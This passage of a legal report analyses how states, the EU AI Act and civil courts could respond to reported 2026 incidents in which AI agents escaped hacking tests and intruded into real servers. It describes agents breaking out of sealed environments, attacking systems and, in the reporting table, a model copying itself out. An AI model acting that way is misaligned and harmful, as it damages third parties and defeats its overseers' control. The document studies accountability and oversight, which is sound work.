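The United Nations has avoided the dispute by adopting nonbinding norms. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts with computers, and the General Assembly endorsed the norm. In 2021 a second group explained that a state which learns of such activity, or is notified of it in good faith, should take reasonable steps within its capacity to end it. The group did not expect states to monitor all traffic on their territory. The United States supported both texts, so a foreign government can hold it to a political promise even if they disagree about the law.

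It is hard to show that a country hosting AI laboratories knew what their agents were doing. No public evidence shows that the American government knew about the July agents while they were running. Hugging Face could not name the operator when it reported the intrusion, and OpenAI stopped the test three days after Hugging Face's announcement. On the narrow reading of the duty, the United States did nothing wrong. Copying a company's private code might also not count as serious harm to another state's rights.

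The next case may be different, because the Court in *Corfu Channel* inferred what Albania knew from the circumstances, and each published escape makes it harder for a government to claim surprise. A country that took the duty seriously would want laboratories to report escapes within hours, an official whom foreign governments can reach at night, and a legal power to halt a test on the company's own machines. The June directive shows that Washington can act on a Friday evening, but American law still gives it no clear power to halt an internal test that is attacking a server in Vienna.

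### When an agent's acts count as a state's

If a state is behind the agent, the victim's government can demand that it stop and pay for the damage, and may take countermeasures if it refuses. These rules come from articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as its army, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. It is also responsible for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

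Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, applies this to AI, arguing that a state that uses an autonomous system for cyber operations is responsible for the consequences it could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not anyone intended them. The argument is strong when the operator is an army. Suppose a military unit sends an agent into an enemy's air defence network, and the agent also breaks into a hospital's computers in a neutral country. The unit is an organ of the state and started the agent, so its government cannot escape responsibility by saying that the agent ignored its orders.

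A private laboratory's accident is harder to attribute to a state. *Governing AI Agents Globally* points out that an agent's acts are not directly attributable to a state and may not be foreseeable. The American government did not instruct OpenAI to run its July test, and regulating a company or buying from it does not amount to controlling it. The firms in the new American programme would act under federal control, so the United States would probably have to answer for what their agents did. The espionage campaign of 2025 lies between these cases. Anthropic believes the group behind it worked for the Chinese state, but attributing the campaign to China would require proof that the state instructed or controlled the group. The group's nationality and choice of targets are not enough.

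### Extraditing the operator

After the agent has stopped, the prosecutor still needs the person who started it. Article 24 of the Budapest Convention makes the treaty's offences extraditable if both countries punish them with a possible sentence of at least one year. If the two countries have an extradition treaty that sets a different minimum, that minimum applies. Many such treaties require a slightly longer possible sentence, which can rule out the basic American hacking offence, as in the Frankfurt example. A state that extradites only under a treaty may use the convention as the basis, so the lack of a bilateral treaty does not have to end a case.

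Article 24 leaves the other grounds for refusal to the requested country's law, but a country that refuses only because of the suspect's nationality must still consider prosecuting at home if asked. In 2018 the English High Court refused to extradite Lauri Love to the United States, where prosecutors accused him of hacking government agencies. It found that extradition would be oppressive given his health and that any trial should take place in England.

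The procedure is much quicker inside the EU. If Austria issued a European Arrest Warrant for the Hungarian operator in Poland, Polish judges would normally have to decide within 60 days of the arrest, or within ten days of the suspect's consent. If Brazil requested the operator's extradition over the hijacked router, Poland might first have to tell Hungary. In *Petruhhin* (2016) the EU's Court of Justice held that a member state which protects its own citizens from extradition outside the EU must, before extraditing a citizen of another member state, give that person's home state the chance to prosecute instead.

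### Suspects nobody will hand over

Russia's constitution and China's extradition law both forbid the surrender of citizens, so an operator who stays in either country is usually safe from a foreign court. But suspects sometimes travel and are arrested abroad. Czech police arrested Yevgeniy Nikulin, a Russian whom the United States accused of hacking LinkedIn, while he was visiting Prague in 2016. Russia and the United States both requested his extradition, and the Czech government sent him to the United States, where a jury convicted him in 2020. American prosecutors often keep charges secret so that suspects do not learn that travel is risky.

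In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none has stood trial. American federal courts cannot begin a trial without the defendant, so such an indictment mainly sets out the evidence, warns other victims and makes foreign travel risky for the accused. Some European countries try defendants in their absence. EU law allows this if the person knew about the trial and the consequences of staying away, or had a lawyer there. Otherwise a convicted person who turns up later is entitled to a new trial. Even if a person convicted in absence never goes to prison, the conviction can let the court confiscate property.

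Governments can impose sanctions without an arrest or a trial. Since 2015, a US executive order has allowed the Treasury to freeze the assets of people behind serious cyber attacks, and Americans may not do business with them. The EU created its own system in 2019 and first used it in July 2020, against six people and three organisations. Sanctions work best against people who have money abroad or need foreign services. An operator under US sanctions would find it hard to rent computers or buy access to a model, since the main suppliers are American.

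Sanctions are fast, but the target can challenge the penalty only after a government has imposed it. European courts can cancel a listing if the evidence is too weak. Governments have used these powers against criminals and state hackers. It is hard to imagine the EU freezing the assets of an American laboratory over a test that went wrong, because that would cut every European customer off from the company's products.

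### Why nobody can extradite a company

Extradition applies only to people. A company exists under the law of the place that registered it, and no foreign court can force it to appear for trial. A foreign prosecutor who wants to punish OpenAI, Anthropic or a smaller operator has to look for property to seize, managers to prosecute, or a prosecutor in the company's own country who is willing to act.

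Property is the most promising of these if the company does business in the prosecutor's country. If a French court convicts and fines an American operator, French authorities can take money from its French bank accounts, or payments that French customers owe it. They cannot simply take money from its French subsidiary, which is a separate company, but they can seize the parent's shares in it. Within the EU, another member state must normally collect the fine as if its own courts had imposed it, even if that state's own law does not punish companies. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' criminal penalties, so if the operator has no assets in Europe, the fine may stay unpaid.

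Managers can be arrested when they travel. In December 2018 Canadian police detained Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at Vancouver airport because the United States wanted to try her for fraud. She spent almost three years on bail while the courts considered her extradition, and went home after a deal with American prosecutors. China detained two Canadians days after her arrest and released them the day she left. A government that arrested an AI executive over an agent's intrusion would have to expect similar pressure. It would also need proof that the executive personally had the intent its hacking law requires.

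## Using the EU AI Act against a developer outside the Union

The European Commission can question, restrict and fine an AI company in San Francisco under the EU AI Act without extraditing anyone. It can fine the company for negligence, so it does not need to find a person who meant the agent to break in, which is the main difficulty for prosecutors after an accidental intrusion.

The Act regulates how companies develop and sell AI. It does not punish the intrusion itself, and its list of prohibited practices does not include hacking. If the Commission fined OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, it would be for failing to assess a risk, secure a model or report an incident. The fine would not depend on what Hugging Face had lost, and Hugging Face would receive none of it.

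### How the Act reaches a company abroad

The Act calls a model's developer its provider. Under the current text of *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act covers every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, for instance through a download, a cloud service or an app.

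The Commission's claim to jurisdiction rests on OpenAI selling its models in the EU, so it does not depend on whether any of the four cloud regions in the Hugging Face case is in Europe. A prosecutor's claim may depend on that, and nobody outside the companies knows the answer. The location of the regions would still affect how serious the Commission considers the case.

Article 2 also covers foreign developers and users of AI systems if the system's output "is used in the Union". This probably doesn't cover an agent in America that runs commands on a server in Frankfurt, because nobody there uses the intruder's commands. The drafters were thinking of a European company that avoids the rules by paying a contractor abroad to sort job applications with AI, and then uses the results in the EU. Even if the rule did apply, it would achieve little. It covers AI systems, meaning finished products,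 and the strictest duties for those concern listed high-risk uses such as recruitment and do not start until December 2027.

The Act therefore reaches a foreign developer mainly through the models it sells in Europe.

### Duties for the most capable models

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with systemic risk. It defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public safety on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold, even if training has not ended.

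A developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that come from developing the model;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft, misuse and the wider effects of a malfunction.

A developer outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before selling any general-purpose model there, unless the model is open-source and carries no systemic risk. The representative keeps the technical documents and deals with the AI Office, which gives the Commission a contact in the EU.

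The Act requires evaluations like ExploitGym, the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped. The Commission would have no reason to object to OpenAI testing how well its models could hack, but it could object to how the company contained them.

The *Code of Practice* (2025) turns these duties into detailed commitments. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, as OpenAI and Anthropic have. Signatories must always consider four risks, two of which, loss of control and offensive hacking, arise when an agent escapes and breaks into other companies' computers. The Code also sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved in an incident.

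| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying itself out of the company | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

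The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

The five-day deadline fits the Hugging Face intrusion best. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were responsible, so the first report was due by 25 July, two weeks after the first command on a Hugging Face server. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (The EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices) links to its own earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and told the affected organisations on 27 July, so its deadline fell between 28 July and 1 August, depending on when it was sure it was responsible.

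These deadlines help regulators learn about an incident but can't help anyone stop an agent, because they run only from when the company notices. A company with poor monitoring can learn of an intrusion late and still report on time. The Commission would have to deal with the poor monitoring under the duty to assess risk.

The Code covers more than the Act clearly does, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes every harm in the table except cybersecurity breaches as such. Copying a company's private code does not obviously cause any of the harms in the definition, although stealing personal data might break EU law protecting fundamental rights. A company that had not signed the Code could therefore argue that it had no duty to report an intrusion like this one.

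### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

Article 2 contains two exclusions for research, and the one in paragraph 6 covers AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company that sells AI will struggle to show this for a model it plans to release. Anthropic might be able to show it for the research model that scanned about 9,000 targets, if the company never meant to turn that model into a product.

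Paragraph 8 matters more to the laboratories. It excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Suppose a laboratory in California sells several models in the EU and is testing a new, unreleased one. The new model's agents escape and break into a server in Vienna. Whether the Commission can act against the laboratory depends largely on paragraph 8.

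The laboratory's lawyers would start with the word "any" and argue that if the Act does not apply to any testing, none of its duties do either. The definition of a general-purpose model supports this argument, because it excludes models that a company uses for research or development before release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers relied on this research exemption when they questioned the Commission's power over the summer's incidents.

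The Commission would argue that the duty to manage systemic risk covers a model's whole life. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) date the start of that life to the large pre-training run, the stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. From then on, the company must continuously assess and reduce risks, before and after release. The Act also expressly lists development as a source of systemic risk, and the duty to notify the Commission during training would make little sense if the Act ignored everything before release.

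The guidelines are not binding by their own terms, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. If the laboratory never releases the new model, it has the better argument, since the Commission would be relying on guidelines and general aims against a clear exclusion. The position is less clear if the laboratory releases the model later, because the Commission could then demand the risk assessment for the model's whole life and ask what the assessment contains about the escape.

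The Commission has a stronger argument if the laboratory made the escaped model by further training one it already sells in Europe. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after the large pre-training run, including training after release, as part of the same model's life. The two would therefore count as a single model that is already on the market, and the exclusion for testing before release would no longer apply. Which models share a pre-training run is usually a trade secret, but the Commission can ask the developer for this information.

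The Commission could also leave the unreleased model aside and treat the escape as evidence about the models the developer sells. A developer normally uses the same staff, monitoring and security for all its models. If nobody noticed for days that agents had reached the internet, the Commission could reasonably ask whether the risk assessments for the commercial models rely on monitoring that doesn't work. This argument seems the most promising because it does not require the Commission to win the dispute over paragraph 8.

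The sentence on real-world testing is of limited use here. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to collect data. OpenAI meant ExploitGym to stay inside a sealed environment, and Anthropic believed its agents faced a simulation. The Commission could argue that an agent attacking a real company is in real-world conditions whatever its operator intended, but the definition describes a planned trial and refers to AI systems, not models.

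The exclusion is less likely to cover the DseWiki agents, because OpenAI deliberately let them read live websites. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the Commission would still have to identify a duty that OpenAI broke, and the duties for models with systemic risk apply only to companies that place such models on the EU market.

Applied to the known incidents, the arguments come out roughly as follows:

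| Incident | Model | Strength of the testing exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | At least one that OpenAI had not released | Strong, unless it shares its pre-training with a model on sale in the EU |
| Anthropic, four runs against the same organisation | Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model | Weak for any run after the model went on sale in the EU |
| Anthropic, malicious software package | Claude Mythos 5, released to selected partners on 9 June | Depends on the date of the run and whether any partner was in the EU |
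| Anthropic, scan of 9,000 targets | Unreleased research model | Strong |
| DseWiki | Not public | Doubtful, because the agents worked on the live web by design |

The *General FAQ* also treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for work essential to a product it sells, or in a way that affects the rights of people in the EU. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model to write its chatbot's code might therefore have already placed that model on the market. The argument is weaker for an agent that steals Europeans' passwords during a test. The test affects their rights, but the rule was meant for companies that use a model in their internal work, not for companies testing one.

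### The gap between the duties and the powers

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models and recall them started on 2 August 2026, to give companies time to prepare. Companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

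All the main incidents happened in that year, between April and July 2026. If the Act covered the tests, OpenAI and Anthropic had duties under it at the time, but nobody could fine them for a breach.

The courts would have to decide whether the Commission can fine the companies now. EU law bars penalties heavier than those the law provided for when the act took place, and the courts apply this principle to many administrative fines as well as to criminal sentences. The companies would say that no fine was available in July. The Commission could reply that the Act, including the fine amounts, had been public since 2024, so nobody can claim surprise. The companies seem to have the better argument for a breach that was over by 2 August, because lawmakers deliberately postponed the fines.

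The Commission can, however, act on a breach that continued after 2 August. If a company's risk assessment was inadequate in July and still uncorrected in September, the Commission can act on the September failing and use the July intrusion to prove it. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers after that date to questions about earlier events. Escapes after 2 August raise no timing problem, so the dates of the losses of control alleged in California's complaint would matter as much to the Commission as to a criminal court.

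### What the Commission has done so far

The first formal step came on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them from the viewpoint of a lawyer who represents such companies. The office asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties to manage risk and report incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests concerned security, safety and copyright, but did not name the recipients. The Commission later said there were more than 30.

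On 7 September, three days after the DseWiki affair became public, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report and was "looking into it". He added that the EU had seen "many losses of control recently", according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). He did not say when the report arrived, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline. Reuters had found that OpenAI officials knew of the agents' activity for weeks. Even a late report might not break the Code, because posts on an open wiki may not amount to a serious cybersecurity breach.

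Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, as Inside IT reported in *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) (EU wants clarity from OpenAI and Anthropic on AI risks). The dpa story, *KI-Angriffe* (2026) (AI attacks), appeared on 9 October. The Commission's scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting on loss of control the same day, according to the European Commission. In her opening remarks, Virkkunen said the Commission's questions covered, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. She repeated the main topics in a speech in Dublin on 14 October, without naming any company.

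*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a later report in which a Commission spokesperson described the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in more detail. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Other details come from press reports rather than named officials. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases as an investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews also reported that the companies had first voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

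On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. Its sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which suggests that the Commission does not accept the laboratories' reading of the testing exclusion. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a spokesperson asked about the report said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

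As of 6 December, the Commission had not confirmed opening any formal proceedings. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law.

Anyone else affected by an intrusion can add to the Commission's file. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool, a tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. The host of DseWiki in Graz, for example, could submit his server logs, which might show more reliably than OpenAI's account how far the agents went.

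### The powers in order

The Commission can use its powers one after another, starting with the mildest:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API (a connection for other software) or to the source code.
3. It can require the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk.
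4. It can restrict a model on the EU market or have the developer withdraw or recall it.
5. It can fine the developer.

A prosecutor in Vienna may wait ten months or more to get a laboratory's internal test logs through mutual legal assistance. The Commission can ask the laboratory for them directly, without going through the US government, and can fine it for refusing or for supplying incorrect or misleading information. The Commission headed its first requests "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may leave such a request unanswered but must not mislead the Commission if it does answer. The AI Act's provision on fines does not distinguish between failing to answer and giving a misleading answer.

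The laboratory could object that its test logs concern an activity the Act doesn't cover. The Commission may request the information it needs to assess compliance, and it would reply that it must know which model escaped and how the laboratory trained it to determine whether the testing exclusion applies. A prosecutor might not see the answers, because the Act requires the Commission to protect confidential information.

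The Commission can evaluate a model when the information it has is insufficient or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. The company has to provide access to the model. Commission officials have no right to enter an office in San Francisco and copy a server, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses access.

A shortage of skilled staff may be the tighter limit on enforcement. Agence Europe reported in June 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them. They want the Commission to go as far as market removal and fines if necessary.

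Before ordering a company to act, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue and accept binding commitments instead. After the July incident, OpenAI might commit to running hacking tests only on machines with no route to the internet and to letting outsiders check them. These commitments would probably protect potential victims better than a fine, and the Commission could obtain them without waiting for a court to interpret paragraph 8.

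Restricting a model is the strongest measure, but it is poorly suited to cases where an agent escapes during a test. The Commission can stop OpenAI from selling a model in Austria but not from testing one in California, and an unreleased model is not on the market. The Commission could threaten to restrict the company's commercial models instead, but carrying out the threat would deprive European customers of a service that was not involved in the test. A court would ask whether a milder measure would have been enough.

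A fine can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. For a laboratory with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million euros, or about eleven days' turnover. For any company with a turnover below 500 million euros, the maximum is 15 million euros.

These are maximums. The Commission must take account of how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and it can consider commitments the company has made under the Code. Before it decides, it must show the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

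Enforcement can take years. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it 120 million euros in December 2025. At the same pace, a case against OpenAI opened in December 2026 would end in late 2028, and it would raise legal questions that no court has answered.

### Collecting a fine from a company with few European assets

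Authorities in every member state can enforce a Commission fine much as they would a domestic judgment. They only have to check that the document is genuine before seizing property under their own rules. The Commission usually does not need their help because large companies pay the fine or provide a bank guarantee while they appeal.

As with a criminal fine, a company that refuses to pay could lose what it owns in the EU, including its shares in European subsidiaries. OpenAI and Anthropic both have subsidiaries in Ireland. In competition cases the Commission can often treat a parent and its subsidiary as a single business and make both liable for one fine. Nobody has tested whether it can do so under the AI Act, where the fine falls on the provider. The Act does not make the developer's authorised representative pay the developer's fine.

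The fine is much harder to collect outside the EU. American courts would probably refuse to enforce it, for the same reason they refuse to enforce foreign criminal penalties.

Data protection authorities in several European countries have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, for collecting photographs of people's faces from the internet. The Dutch authority fined it 30.5 million euros in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. The Dutch authority said it would look into holding the company's directors personally responsible.

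The comparison does not work for OpenAI, which has millions of European users and would lose far more by leaving the market than by paying a single fine of 3 per cent of its turnover. The threat of losing that market is the Commission's main leverage over a large foreign laboratory. The Commission has almost no leverage over a small developer that offers a free model on a website, has no paying European customers, and would not mind a ban.

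### Open-weight models and criminal operators

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, but only if the model carries no systemic risk. A Chinese laboratory that releases a model above the training threshold has the same duties as OpenAI to assess risk and report incidents. Virkkunen's requests also went to Chinese firms.

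These duties have most effect before release. Afterwards the Commission can tell the developer to stop distributing the model, and the developer can take it off its own website, but neither can reach the copies that people already have. The developer also may not learn that an agent using its model has broken into a hospital's computers, in which case it cannot report the incident.

Someone who changes a model can legally become its developer, with duties of their own. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission set the threshold high to spare the many businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes. But removing a model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that power, so a person who publishes a version that no longer refuses to hack will normally have none of these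 duties.

The Act is even less useful against the operator. The Hungarian in Poland who sends an agent into a server in Vienna is in the EU and uses an AI system there, so Article 2 may well cover him. But users have few duties outside high-risk uses, and none of those duties prohibits hacking. Even if one did apply, a fine under the Act would add little to a prison sentence for the intrusion. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so it may not apply if the operator is a foreign army or intelligence service.

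The Commission can press the company whose model the criminal used. The Code treats offensive hacking as a systemic risk, so a developer has to consider how criminals might get round its safeguards, and improve the safeguards when they succeed. After the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, for instance, the Commission could have asked how the group persuaded the model that it was doing legitimate security work, but it had no power to require an answer until August 2026.

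Csernatoni and Pawlak doubt that Europe should rely on developers' safeguards at all. They argue that the EU's rules suit human operators and static software better than agents that act on their own at machine speed, and that the American government can pressure the companies Europe depends on. In February 2026 the US defence secretary told Anthropic to allow unrestricted military use of Claude or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to drop two of its limits, on fully autonomous killing and domestic mass surveillance, and the department declared it a supply chain risk. A company in a similar dispute might have to choose between its government's demands and its promises to the Commission.

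## Suing across borders for damages or an injunction

Fines under the EU AI Act and criminal fines go into public funds, so the owner of a hacked server who wants to recover the cost usually has to settle with the operator or sue. In many countries negligence is enough for a civil claim, so it matters less that an accidental break-in involved no criminal intent.

Suppose a hotel-booking company has its head office in Vienna and owns servers there and in Frankfurt, Lyon, Milan and Rotterdam. During a hacking test, agents run by an AI laboratory in San Francisco escape and wipe the booking data at all five sites. The company spends 100,000 euros per site on repairs and loses 400,000 euros in bookings, so it wants 900,000 euros in damages.

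### Where to sue

An EU regulation called Brussels I Recast determines which member state's courts may hear a civil case. Its basic rule is that the claimant sues in the member state where the defendant lives. If the Hungarian operator living in Poland had wiped the servers, the company could claim the full amount in a Polish court.

The company could also sue where the "harmful event" occurred. In *Bier* (1976), a Dutch nursery that watered its plants from the Rhine wanted to sue a French mine in the Netherlands for putting salt into the river. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted "harmful event" to let claimants choose between the place of the damage and the place of the event that caused it. But a court that has the case only because damage arose in its country normally deals only with that damage. A Vienna court would therefore compensate the company for the Vienna server but not for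 the other four.

A company cannot sue in a country just because it suffered an indirect loss there. In *Dumez France* (1990), two French companies lost money when their German subsidiaries failed, and blamed German banks for cancelling a loan. The court held that they could not sue in France, because the direct damage had happened to the subsidiaries in Germany. If the booking company had a French parent, the parent would likewise be unable to sue in France over its indirect losses.

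These rules mostly concern defendants based in the EU. For a laboratory in San Francisco, the regulation leaves each member state to apply its own law, with uneven results:

- German courts accept a claim if the defendant acted in Germany or the harm occurred there.
- French courts do much the same, and a claimant who lives in France can also sue a defendant from outside the EU there, whatever the case's connection with France.
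- Austria's special rule for damage claims is mainly about injuries and physical objects, and depends on where the defendant acted. The company would probably have to use another rule, which lets courts hear a money claim against a foreigner who owns property in Austria, provided the property is not worth far less than the claim.

The company might therefore find it easier to sue in Frankfurt over the Frankfurt server than in Vienna over the Vienna one. The EU's jurisdiction rules cover the laboratory's Irish subsidiary, but the subsidiary did not run the test. The company also could not sue the subsidiary and add the laboratory under the regulation's co-defendant rule, which covers only defendants based in the EU.

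### Five servers, five laws

A German court may have to apply another country's law. In every EU member state except Denmark, the Rome II regulation determines which country's law governs a claim for harm outside a contract. Its main rule is to apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the defendant acted or where the indirect consequences fall. This can be the law of a non-EU country, so a court would apply Virginia law to damage to a server in Virginia.

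When the European Commission proposed the regulation in 2003, it explained that if damage occurs in several countries, each country's law applies to its own share. The booking company's case would then be split among five countries' laws, even if a single court heard all of it. The lost bookings would be split the same way, according to which server's failure caused them.

| Server | Usual basis of liability for an accident | If the agent had only copied files |
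|---|---|---|
| Vienna | Fault, which the claimant normally proves | Purely financial loss recoverable only in limited cases |
| Frankfurt | Fault, and wiped data can count as damaged property | Purely financial loss recoverable only in limited cases |
| Lyon | Any fault, including slight carelessness | Recoverable |
| Milan | For a dangerous activity, the defendant must prove it took all suitable precautions | Recoverable if the loss counts as unjust |
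| Rotterdam | Breach of a duty of care, written or unwritten | Recoverable |

German and Austrian law compensate purely financial loss when the defendant broke a law meant to protect the victim. Laws against hacking qualify, but the claimant must then prove the intent that the offence requires. Trade secret claims are easier, because an EU directive provides for damages if the defendant "knew or ought to have known" that it was obtaining the secrets unlawfully.

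The law is unsettled on whether damage to hacked data occurs where the server is located or where the data's owner does business. If a court chose the owner's place of business, Austrian law would cover all five sites. That rule would be simpler, and cloud companies would find it harder to change the applicable law by moving data. For 30 separate companies in twelve countries, the laws of all twelve would apply under either approach.

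Rome II also has exceptions. If both sides have their habitual residence in one country, that country's law applies, so Austrian law would govern the whole claim against an operator based in Vienna. Two American companies may not benefit from this rule, because the regulation treats each US state as a separate country. A court can also apply the law of a country with a "manifestly closer" connection, for instance when the victim was already the operator's customer under a contract. The laboratory could ask for California law because it planned and ran the test there, but the exception is narrow and all the damage was in Europe. The parties may also agree on a law after the event, which would be sensible here because five laws are otherwise involved.

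Rome II does not cover privacy claims. A hotel guest whose data the agent stole would rely on national rules or on EU data protection law, which lets people sue for damages in the country where they live.

### Suing at the laboratory's home

A company can always be sued where it has its headquarters, so a California court would clearly have power over the laboratory. The laboratory could ask the judge to send the case to a more convenient court abroad, but a defendant sued at home has difficulty winning such a request. Each side normally pays its own lawyers, and some American lawyers work for a share of the winnings. Before trial, the Viennese company could demand the agents' transcripts and the staff's messages through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence.

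A US federal statute lets a judge order a company in the judge's district to produce documents for use in a foreign lawsuit, including one in Europe. The judge may refuse, but an order can cover internal test logs, which European orders to service providers probably cannot.

#### The federal hacking statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a criminal law that also allows victims to sue. A claimant usually has to show a loss of at least 5,000 dollars within one year, including the reasonable costs of investigation, repairs and interrupted service, and can then recover only economic damages. The claimant must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The statute bars claims for negligent software design, so the company could not base its claim on an argument that the laboratory negligently designed the agent.

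Courts apply the threshold strictly, as the Irish airline Ryanair's case against Booking.com shows. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had violated the Act by having others collect data from parts of Ryanair's website, and put the loss at exactly 5,000 dollars. In January 2025 the judge overturned the verdict because Ryanair had not proved even that much loss. The booking company's repair bills would easily meet the threshold, but the volunteers who cleaned up DseWiki might struggle to put a dollar value on their time.

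Intent is the harder requirement. A civil claim depends on a violation of the statute, so the company must prove that someone intended the unauthorised access, but only that this is more likely than not.

*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) creates a separate difficulty for claimants injured abroad. The European Community and 26 member states had sued an American tobacco company under the federal racketeering statute, alleging that it took part in a scheme to launder drug money through cigarette sales. The Supreme Court presumes that American statutes do not apply abroad unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. It found that Congress had done so for some of the racketeering offences but, by four votes to three, not for the victims' right to sue. Private claimants therefore had to show an injury in the United States.

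The laboratory would apply the same reasoning to the hacking statute. Congress expressly extended the offences to computers abroad, but the provision on civil claims refers only to "any person" who suffers damage or loss, and the Court had found similar words in the racketeering statute insufficient. The company would reply that the definition of a protected computer, which includes some foreign machines, applies to the whole statute. In 2018 a federal court in Seattle allowed Ryanair to proceed against Expedia on roughly that basis, but the Supreme Court has not decided the point. In *Yegiazaryan v. Smagin* (2023) the Court took a flexible view of where an injury occurs. It let a man living in Russia sue under the racketeering statute because the defendant had obstructed his attempts to collect a California judgment. It would be harder to describe the wiping of servers in five European cities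 as an American injury.

#### California's hacking law

California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act is more promising. Data owners can sue, there is no 5,000-dollar threshold, and a court can award lawyers' fees and, for malicious conduct, punitive damages. The law also treats a person who causes access to a computer in one jurisdiction from another as having accessed it in both. Since the laboratory acted in San Francisco, the company would not be asking California to regulate conduct in Austria.

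The defendant still has to act "knowingly". Since 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but it leaves other defences available, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. The section stops a laboratory from blaming the agent, but it does not establish that anyone at the laboratory knew of the access. The hacking law expressly attributes a child's conduct to the parent in civil cases but has no similar rule for AI agents.

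If the company sued in Frankfurt under German law, German law would also decide which defences the laboratory could use.

### The American actions so far

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, brought the suit that tests these provisions most directly. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST sued OpenAI's company and foundation in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. According to Lotz, LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access to Hugging Face "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to disable the safeguards and give agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

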